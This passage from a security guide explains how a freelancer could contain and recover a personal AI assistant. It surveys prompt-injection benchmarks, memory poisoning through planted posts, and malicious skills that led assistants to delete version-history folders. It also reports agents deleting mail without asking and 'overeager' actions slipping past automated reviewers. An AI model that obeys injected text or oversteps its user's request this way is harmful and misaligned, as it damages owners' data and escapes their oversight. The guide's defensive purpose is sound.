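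If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, that would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred was only 63%, so the chances can't have been equal and independent. In some situations, nearly every attempt probably failed, while in others one soon succeeded. An average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for Dana's assistant, which faces the same few situations every day, and those might be of either kind.

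Anthropic and Gray Swan have since moved to a harder test. TechFeed explains that Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old benchmark. The UK and US government institutes for AI safety and standards helped develop the new one, which has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for attackers with up to 15 attempts:

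| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on a single attempt, twice the rate of the older Opus 4.7. The benchmark changed between the two tests, so this doesn't show that Opus 5 is worse.

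GPT-5.6 Sol did considerably better in OpenAI's own tests than in this table. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks through the chat succeeded, and 3.77% of indirect ones. Both companies' results could be right, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. An advertisement could truthfully give the model's failure rate as 0.05%, but Dana would also need the indirect rate and the table's figure to judge how it might handle her email. VentureBeat compared what four developers publish and found that they disagree even on what to test. Meta's figures, for example, measure a separate set of filters, not the model.

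### How much a zero proves

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browsing assistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports that none of the attacks in 129 scenarios succeeded.

By the usual statistical standard, seeing no successful attacks in 129 scenarios can't rule out a true success rate of 2.3%. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the assistant will meet, a rate that high would produce no successes in about one test out of 20. Real attackers also don't choose at random, because they keep the methods that work. The test used Anthropic's own software, whereas Dana would be running the model in OpenClaw, and the group-chat attacks on Opus 4.6 showed how much one wrong label in the surrounding software can matter.

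A large number of attacks can also be misleading. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a big collection may consist of one attack repeated with small changes, and reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. LivePI's 50 email attacks came from ten templates, each used for five goals. A model that recognises a template may well resist all five versions, so the 50 results are less informative than results from 50 unrelated attacks would be.

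It helps when someone other than the developer does the testing. In December 2026, Gray Swan opened a public tracker of how models behave in such tests. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also does private testing for AI companies.

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Google models resisted prompt injection best. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse. Attackers succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

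This is awkward for owners who care most about privacy. If Dana ran an open-weight model on her own hardware, it could summarise a confidential contract without sending it to an AI company. But a stranger would be more likely to succeed in using an email to take control of the assistant that had read the contract. She could keep the open-weight model for confidential documents, in a VM with no mailbox or internet access, and use a model that is harder to trick for email.

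## How does an owner recover after a compromise?

Even the most resistant models in Gray Swan's public tracker let some attacks through, so an owner should know what to do when one succeeds. Suppose that on Tuesday night, a stranger's email gets Dana's assistant to install a malicious package. On Wednesday morning she notices a €90 train ticket she never asked for and, in the assistant's sent folder, a large email to an address she doesn't know. Her latest snapshot of the VM is from Sunday.

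### What Sunday's snapshot undoes

Restoring the snapshot replaces the VM's disk with Sunday's copy. This removes the package and every other change made inside the VM since then, even if the attacker had root, assuming they didn't get past the hypervisor. It doesn't undo anything that happened outside the VM.

| What happened | Does the snapshot undo it? | What Dana still has to do |
|---|---|---|
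| The package changed files in the VM | Yes | Nothing more in the VM |
| A false note entered the assistant's memory last Friday | No, the snapshot contains it | Find the note and delete it |
| The assistant damaged files in a shared folder | No | Restore them from her desktop's own backup |
| The attacker added a forwarding rule to the mailbox | No | Delete the rule in the provider's settings |
| The assistant emailed a client | No | Contact the client |
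| The attacker copied forwarded letters | No | Tell the people concerned |
| The assistant bought a ticket | No | Cancel it or dispute the charge |

A restored VM can also repeat the accident. The stranger's email is still on the mail provider's server, and the assistant no longer has any record of reading it, so the assistant may read the email and install the package again. If it bought a ticket on Monday at Dana's request, it might buy a second one. Dana should keep the restored VM offline until she has deleted the email and checked the scheduled jobs.

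Rebuilding means installing the operating system and OpenClaw from scratch, then adding back only the data the assistant needs. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends doing this regularly, and immediately if the assistant behaves strangely. An attacker may keep control through a small change that a malware scanner could easily miss, such as a new scheduled task or a tool that no longer needs approval. A rebuild removes such changes even if Dana never finds them, as long as she doesn't restore them from her backup.

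Microsoft describes two ways to back up OpenClaw's data. A copy of its whole folder includes tokens and other credentials, while a copy of the workspace leaves them out. The workspace copy suits Dana better, because she'll be replacing the credentials anyway. But the workspace holds the assistant's notes and instructions, which an attacker may have edited.

### False notes in memory

At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads files that describe the assistant's behaviour, its owner, its background tasks and what it has learned. The assistant can edit these files. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar distinguishes injected text that disappears with the session from injected text that reaches memory, which he compares to a backdoor that loads every time.

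Anthropic expects the problem to grow as assistants keep more material between sessions, and lists mounted workspaces as one place where planted text can survive. Dana's shared folder is on her desktop, so rebuilding the VM wouldn't clean it.

Planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Five OpenClaw assistants with different personalities, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, read it during their periodic background checks. Some posts recommended software with a known security flaw, some promoted the riskier of two invented financial products, and some cited academic papers that don't exist. The researchers then asked the assistants for help on the same subjects.

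By default, OpenClaw ran these checks in the same session as the owner's chat, so the model could draw on a post that the owner had never seen. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the assistant with a bold personality repeated the false claim in 61% of runs, and the sceptical assistant did so in 17%.

To test whether the claims would last, the group asked the assistants to save their notes and then started a new session:

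| Request to save, and what the assistant had read | Saved the false claim | Misled in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| No request, one false post | 0% | 0% |
| Casual request, one false post | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Explicit request, one false post | 91.1% | 75.6% |
| Explicit request, one false post among 20 | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The last row is closest to ordinary browsing. Web search reduced the 75.6% to 42.2%, but even with search the assistants often failed to correct a claim they could have checked.

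The zero in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenClaw can also be set to save notes automatically before it shortens a long conversation. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues tested one small model on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, and a later update removes uneventful background checks from the session's record. They argue that the risk remains as long as background checks and chat share a session, but they didn't test the newer version.

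If the assistant saved a false claim on Friday, Dana's Sunday snapshot contains it. A note like "Marta's new account number is…" looks ordinary and has no suspicious command for a scanner to find, so Dana has to check whether the saved notes are true. This is much easier if each one has a source and a date. She should also remove the message the claim came from, or the assistant could save the same claim again.

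### Skills that put the text back

Some OpenClaw skills add their own guidance each time the assistant starts, before it sees a message from its owner. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 malicious skills that used this feature to present harmful actions as normal good practice. In one example, the guidance described the folders that store a project's version history as disposable. When the user later asked the assistant to free up disk space, it deleted those folders.

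The group tried two everyday requests with each skill on six models, for 312 runs. The attacks succeeded 16.0% to 64.2% of the time, depending on the model, and 94% of the skills got past existing scanners. These rates combine harms of very different severity, since eight of the skills only inserted things like advertisements and another eight aimed at unsafe advice. The assistants also had full access to a simulated home folder. Dana's VM would have protected her own files from the deletions, but not the assistant's files.

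Deleting the planted guidance doesn't help while the skill that planted it is still installed, because the skill adds it again at the next start. A snapshot made after the installation contains the skill, and so does a rebuilt VM if Dana reinstalls everything she had before. The skill may also have been there for months before a request triggered it, so a snapshot older than the first sign of trouble isn't necessarily safe. Dana should reinstall only the skills she needs and read their guidance first, since a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

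### What to do first

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells owners to stop the Gateway, replace its secrets, check what happened and then collect evidence. Dana's accounts require some additional steps. She should work from her phone, in case the attacker has also reached her desktop.

1. **Pause the VM and disconnect its network.** The assistant can do no more damage, and pausing preserves more evidence than shutting down. OpenClaw's default log is in a temporary folder, which many systems empty when they restart.
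2. **Revoke the tokens, starting with the vault's.** A thief can use copied tokens without the VM. If the old vault token still worked, the thief could read each new password as Dana saved it.
3. **Replace the passwords, starting with the assistant's mailbox.** A thief who still controlled the mailbox could reset the others.
4. **Sign out every session.** If Dana did this before changing a password, the thief could log straight back in.
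5. **Check forwarding rules, connected apps and recovery addresses.** They can give a thief access that survives a new password.
6. **Save the logs.** The records in the paused VM can't change, so they can wait until now. Online services may delete theirs after a while.
7. **Build a new VM from a clean image.** Dana should install all updates and use new tokens. By this stage nothing from the old machine should still work.
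8. **Review the old memory, then restore what passes.** This comes last because the new assistant will start using whatever she gives it.

She should finish steps 3 to 5 for the mailbox before moving on to the other logins, because otherwise a hidden forwarding rule could send the thief the reset link for the rail account.

If the mailbox is on Gmail, changing its password cancels the tokens that give programs access to mail, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. A connection already open over IMAP can last until its access token expires, usually an hour. The rule doesn't cover app passwords, which are separate passwords for individual programs, or programs built with Apps Script, Google's scripting tool. Dana has to remove those herself. She also has to revoke the calendar token in her own Google account, because that's where she issued it.

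Google's *Gmail security tips* lists the settings to inspect: forwarding addresses, filters that forward or delete messages, people with access to the account, and the addresses under "Send mail as". Google also suggests checking scheduled emails. A new password may not stop a message the attacker has already scheduled.

To replace the vault token, Dana can create a new service account or have 1Password issue another token for the existing one. 1Password's *Manage service accounts* says the reissued token has the same permissions as the old token. If the old account could open more than it needed, this is a good time to create one with narrower access.

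McKerchar says no automated method reliably finds poisoned memory, so a person has to read it. Dana should open the files in a text editor on her desktop, because asking the assistant to check them would feed the suspect text back to the model. Daily copies of the files would help, because a comparison program could show which lines are new. Her assistant probably has only a few pages of notes, so she might find it easier to delete them and write down her preferences again.

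### How separate accounts shorten the work

If replacing a password and signing out old sessions takes five minutes per account, Dana needs 20 minutes for the mailbox and the three logins in the vault. An owner who had unlocked a full password manager in the VM could have 220 accounts to reset, as in the earlier example, which would take more than 18 hours.

An owner whose own mailbox was on the VM would have to recover using an email account that the thief might be reading. Dana's mailbox was never on the VM, so she can use it to receive security alerts and warn her clients. She can close the assistant's account for a week without losing her own mail. She also doesn't have to sort her own messages from the attacker's, because she never writes from the assistant's address.

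Companies with hundreds of secrets may not be able to replace them all at once. 1Password offers business customers a report of the items a service account has used, with the time and action, which they can use to decide which secrets to replace first. Dana has only three logins, so she can assume that the thief has read them all.

### Working out what happened

As with the thefts described earlier, the mail provider's log will show only an authorised message from the assistant's account, so Dana has to compare several records to find the cause. In this invented example, every entry could be innocent by itself:

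| Time | Where Dana finds it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:58 | Mail provider | A message arrives from an unknown sender |
| 03:00 | Assistant's transcript | The assistant reads the message |
| 03:01 | Assistant's transcript | The assistant runs an installation command |
| 03:02 | Proxy on Dana's desktop | The VM connects to a permitted download site |
| 03:09 | Mail provider | The assistant's account sends an 8 MB email |

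Without the transcript, she'd have little to connect the first message to the last. An attacker with root could have rewritten the original, so she needs the hourly copies on her desktop. A workspace backup wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't include the transcripts.

McKerchar recommends logging every tool call with its time, arguments (minus any secrets), target and whether it succeeded. He also recommends logging outgoing connections and changes to memory. Dana's hourly copies should include all these logs.

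An attacker could still falsify the newest log entries between hourly copies. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes a VM that continuously sends every log to outside storage, which shortens that window. An attacker with root could stop the transfer, but an unexplained break in the logs at 3 a.m. would alert Dana that something might be wrong.

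Password manager records can show whether someone used a stolen token elsewhere. 1Password's audit log for business customers includes the device, location and internet address behind an event. If the vault token was used from an address that isn't Dana's, the attacker has probably copied it. If she has no such record, she should assume that the attacker took everything the assistant could read.

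### Harm that stays done

Dana can ask the recipient to delete the 8 MB email, but she can't make them. If it contained the assistant's whole mailbox, the attacker now has every client letter she forwarded and hadn't deleted. She should tell the affected clients what the letters contained and, where the law requires it, report the loss to a regulator. She should also call to warn Marta, who might otherwise believe a message from the assistant's address about new bank details.

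She can make some of the stolen information useless by quickly changing the code on the key safe and asking the law firm for a new video link. The rail company may refund the €90, or she can dispute the charge with her card provider. If the attacker deleted mail from a Gmail account and emptied the trash, Google may still be able to recover it.

Dana can't make the merger secret again. The law firm may need to warn its client or bring the announcement forward, so she should call the firm as soon as she has stopped the VM and revoked the tokens, even if she doesn't yet know exactly what the attacker read.

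## How much usefulness does containment cost?

Dana could have avoided that call to the law firm by never letting the assistant see anything about the merger. But the assistant can do less for her as she withholds more of her work. Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on which tasks they hinder and how much loss they prevent.

### Five tasks, one permission at a time

Suppose Dana wants five things from the assistant: a morning briefing on her appointments and any mail that needs an answer, help with scheduling, replies to routine mail, train bookings, and a tidier archive of old files. Each row of this table adds one permission to those above it. "Extra step" means Dana has to do something brief, such as forwarding a message. A task fails if her share takes about as long as doing the whole task herself.

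| Permission added | Briefing | Scheduling | Mail | Travel | Old files | What it newly exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A VM with web access | Fails | Fails | Fails | Extra step | Extra step | Whatever Dana types or copies in |
| Its own mailbox | Fails | Fails | Extra step | Extra step | Extra step | Forwarded mail, which it could send to anyone |
| Read-only calendar | Extra step | Extra step | Extra step | Extra step | Extra step | Every entry it can read |
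| Vault with three logins | Extra step | Extra step | Extra step | Works | Extra step | Three accounts and a stored card |
| Reading Dana's own mailbox | Works | Extra step | Extra step | Works | Extra step | Her whole archive, and accounts with email resets |
| Sending as Dana and editing her calendar | Works | Works | Works | Works | Extra step | Her name, and every appointment |
| Write access to her documents | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Client archive and tax records |

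These entries come from reasoning about the permissions, not from a test. The fourth row is Dana's current setup, where nothing fails. She forwards the mail she wants covered, creates the events the assistant proposes, and copies old files into the VM.

The last three permissions would remove those steps, but they expose much more than the first four. Reading her mailbox lets the assistant complete only one more task, the briefing, but in the earlier example it could also open 170 more accounts through password resets.

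Sorting old files can go wrong because the instruction is vague. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a user who asked OpenClaw to organise and archive old email. OpenClaw classified many of the messages as expired and deleted them without asking. If the assistant made that mistake with copies in the VM, Dana would only have to copy the files again.

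### What a smaller loss is worth

Anthropic's way of judging risk, by how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, can be written as a formula:

Expected loss per year = chance of a failure in a year × damage it could do

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant has a 5% chance each year of falling under an attacker's control, and that the attacker could then reach $20,000 worth of money and data. The expected loss is 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000 a year. If containment reduces the reachable loss to $500, the expected loss falls to $25 a year. Containment is therefore worthwhile if the owner values the added effort and lost tasks at less than $975 a year.

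For an owner who values their time at $30 an hour, $975 pays for 32.5 hours. If setup takes 12 hours, maintenance takes an hour a month, and the extra steps take six minutes a week, the first year takes 29.2 hours, worth $876. The time spent in each later year is worth $516. Containment is worth it in this example, though only narrowly in the first year.

A different probability could reverse the answer. At 2% a year, containment would save only $390, less than it costs to maintain, while at 10% it would save $1,950. The probability is also the number owners know least about. Benchmarks measure how often attempted attacks succeed, not how often anyone attacks a freelance translator, and they provide little information about accidents like Summer Yue's.

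The damage is also hard to estimate. Dana can look up the balance on her prepaid card, but a leaked merger might lose her a client, lead to a lawsuit or do her no harm. It could also harm the law firm and its client, who never chose the risk and aren't included in her calculation.

Even an exact expected cost doesn't show whether the owner could recover from the loss. A 5% chance of losing $20,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million both have an expected cost of $1,000 a year. Many people could recover from losing $20,000, but losing $1 million would ruin most freelancers. An owner can reasonably pay more than the expected saving to rule out such a loss, for the same reason people buy fire insurance.

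The formula still helps compare permissions. Even without knowing the exact chance of an attack, Dana can see that giving the assistant access to her documents adds a large possible loss and lets it complete only one occasional task.

### Asking permission instead

An owner could give the assistant wide access and approve each action. This keeps every task possible and works well if the owner reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests, compared with about 93% in Anthropic's earlier count. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more critically than a request to run one command.

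To test this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The usual name for this decline is approval fatigue. (The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Dana would.)

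Prompts are also hard to judge when they show a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide properly. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

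People may supervise an assistant better when they can understand the consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

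Based on the study's totals, about 40% of the excessive actions went through when people had to approve each action, and about 46% with the automated reviewer. The standing rules let through the most, about 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with rules approved more. It does show that an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later. A read-only calendar token is closer to a "never" rule, because no one can approve an edit by clicking through a prompt.

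Containment can also reduce the number of permission prompts. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands that stay within set limits on files and network access run without approval, and the user is notified only when a command tries to exceed those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a session with 100 prompts would have 16, few enough that the user might read them all.

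Dana may not see the same reduction in prompts, because programmers often spend hours in one project folder while her assistant moves between mail, trains and invoices. The remaining prompts need more care, since approving one lets the assistant cross a boundary.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) rates both human approval and sandboxing "high" for security. For autonomy, it rates approval low and sandboxing medium, and it expects approval to cause longer delays. These ratings are Goel's judgements, not measurements. The high security rating for approval seems generous given the test with paid testers, though Goel also warns about fatigue.

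### Letting another model decide

Automated review is meant to remove the prompts but keep the check. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reviews an assistant's actions. Routine actions, such as reading files, pass without review. A separate model reviews riskier actions, based on the user's messages and the proposed action. It doesn't receive the assistant's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the assistant has read, which might contain injected instructions.

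The reviewing model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. This stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. The model then reconsiders the blocked actions step by step, which reduced that rate to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions. The share of "overeager" actions that got through, where Claude went further than the user wanted, rose from 6.6% to 17%.

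The 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. If Dana wrote "clean up my inbox", a reviewing model could likewise mistake that for permission to delete her mail.

Automated review did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a person had approved. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six, so adding their approval to the automated check would have helped little. Anthropic has an interest in promoting its feature, but it admits that automated review may be worse than a person who checks every action carefully. It recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

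A rate of 0.4% means one unnecessary block in 250 harmless actions. LivePI's defence also interfered little, holding or blocking about 1% of harmless tool calls. When auto mode blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer method, so the work can continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Automated review therefore costs less usefulness than containment, but it leaves the full damage possible whenever it fails. In the invented example, a reviewer that stopped 83% of harm would reduce the expected loss from $1,000 to $170 a year, while containment would reduce it to $25. Using both would bring it to about $4. (This assumes that the reviewer catches attacks as often as overeager actions, which a determined attacker would try to prevent.)

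### Why so few people use a sandbox

Many people who use AI coding agents don't isolate them, which might suggest that containment isn't worth the trouble. Before building SideKernel, his sandbox for Macs, Prasakis surveyed 80 people online. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox or other isolated environment, seven had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) never had.

The 35 could give several reasons:

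| Reason for never using a sandbox | People |
|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of a good option | 11 |
| Benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Most of these people had never considered whether containment was worth the lost usefulness. The seven who relied on a built-in sandbox had some isolation, so "never" overstates how many worked without any.

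People who had tried a sandbox had more specific complaints. Of the 33 current and former users, eight disliked having to recreate their tools, settings and logins, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Prasakis found his respondents through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's online forums and chat channels. A third of the 68 worked in security, so he expects real use to be considerably lower than 38.2%. He treats the survey as an informal guide to what his product needed. With groups this small, a few different answers would change the percentages noticeably.

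The results only partly apply to personal assistants. Dana doesn't need to open network ports to test a website, as programmers often do, but containment does add file sharing and login setup to her week. Many people who use personal assistants know less about computers than these respondents, so they are probably even less likely to have considered a VM.

Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, which makes a bad deletion easier to undo. Someone who finds a sandbox pointless for a coding project might still want one for an assistant that reads their mail. Products such as Muse provide a VM that users don't have to set up, so people with little interest in building a sandbox may still use one.

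### Pointless, or free to work alone?

Critics of tight limits can point out that an assistant's value comes largely from private information. Kilo concedes this about OpenClaw, but argues that owners can get most of the value without giving it access to their own accounts. Claude's chat product runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's files, and Anthropic admits that this keeps both the possible damage and what Claude can do there minimal.

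Still, some popular uses need little private information. Zheng and colleagues mention assistants that filter news from over 100 sources into a daily briefing or turn a collection of web links into a searchable library. Wide access also doesn't guarantee that an assistant will finish a task. Kilo cites product designer Tommaso Nervegna, who found that OpenClaw succeeded at about 60% of complex tasks. Newer models probably do better, but an estimate of the usefulness lost to a limit should include only tasks the assistant would otherwise complete.

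The opposing view is that limits make an assistant more useful because its owner doesn't have to watch it. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so it can run without approvals. The company also says an agent that can only read a database suits many more situations than one that can change live data.

The invented example supports this view. If leaving the contained assistant unattended quadrupled the chance of a compromise to 20%, the expected loss would rise from $25 to $100 a year. With the same chance but $20,000 within reach, the expected loss would be $4,000 a year. Dana's assistant does much of its work overnight, when it would usually have to wait until morning if it couldn't act alone.

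Automated review, like limits, can let an assistant work unattended. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default. Leaving an assistant alone also gives mistakes more time to spread, and the VM makes them harder for outside security software to notice.

Which view is right for an owner depends mostly on how often they must repeat the extra steps. Dana forwards about three messages a week and has a few calls, so the limits take very little of her time, and the case for unattended work is stronger for her. An owner who wants help with 100 emails a day would spend nearly 70 hours forwarding them over 250 working days, at ten seconds each. At $30 an hour, that is about $2,100, more than twice what containment saves in the example.

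That owner might reasonably let the assistant read a work mailbox directly, while keeping the other restrictions in place and personal accounts registered to a different address. The assistant could then answer routine mail, but an attacker couldn't use the mailbox to reset the passwords on the personal accounts.

### Permissions that pile up

A setup can start with narrow limits and lose them gradually. Dana notices a missing permission immediately because a task stops, but nothing reminds her to remove permissions the assistant no longer needs.

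In March, she might share her documents for a tax return. In June, she lets the assistant read her mailbox to find an old booking, and in September she lets it edit her calendar during a busy week. Each decision saves time, but if she reverses none of them, the assistant has nearly everything in the table by autumn, and her only practical gain may be a faster briefing.

By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command in practice, for example by allowing any Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

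Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the task, the risk, the environment and how well they knew the agent, so a permission that made sense when it was granted may be wrong later. Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has clicked "yes" ten times may just be tired.

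Auto mode deals with part of the problem by suspending rules broad enough to let any code run, but those rules return when the user switches to another mode. An expiring permission avoids this because Dana doesn't have to remember to remove it.

In SideKernel, the assistant starts with access to one project folder. If it needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it requests that file by name, and a prompt appears outside the sandbox, where the assistant can't answer it. If the user agrees, SideKernel supplies the file without giving the assistant access to the folder it came from. Each request takes the user a few seconds, and the assistant never gets standing access to the rest of the files.

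Dana could use the same idea for her old files. She would copy one year's folder into the VM, let the assistant sort the copies, and check the result before replacing anything on her desktop. Then she would delete the copies from the VM. If she did this on two days a year, the assistant could access the files about 0.5% of the time.

That doesn't necessarily reduce the risk by 99.5%. An attacker who already controlled the VM could wait for the files to arrive, copy them within seconds and keep them after the permission expired. Dana would be safer starting from a clean VM with no mailbox and no internet access except to the language model. She should also set the end date when she grants the permission, while she remembers why the assistant needs it.
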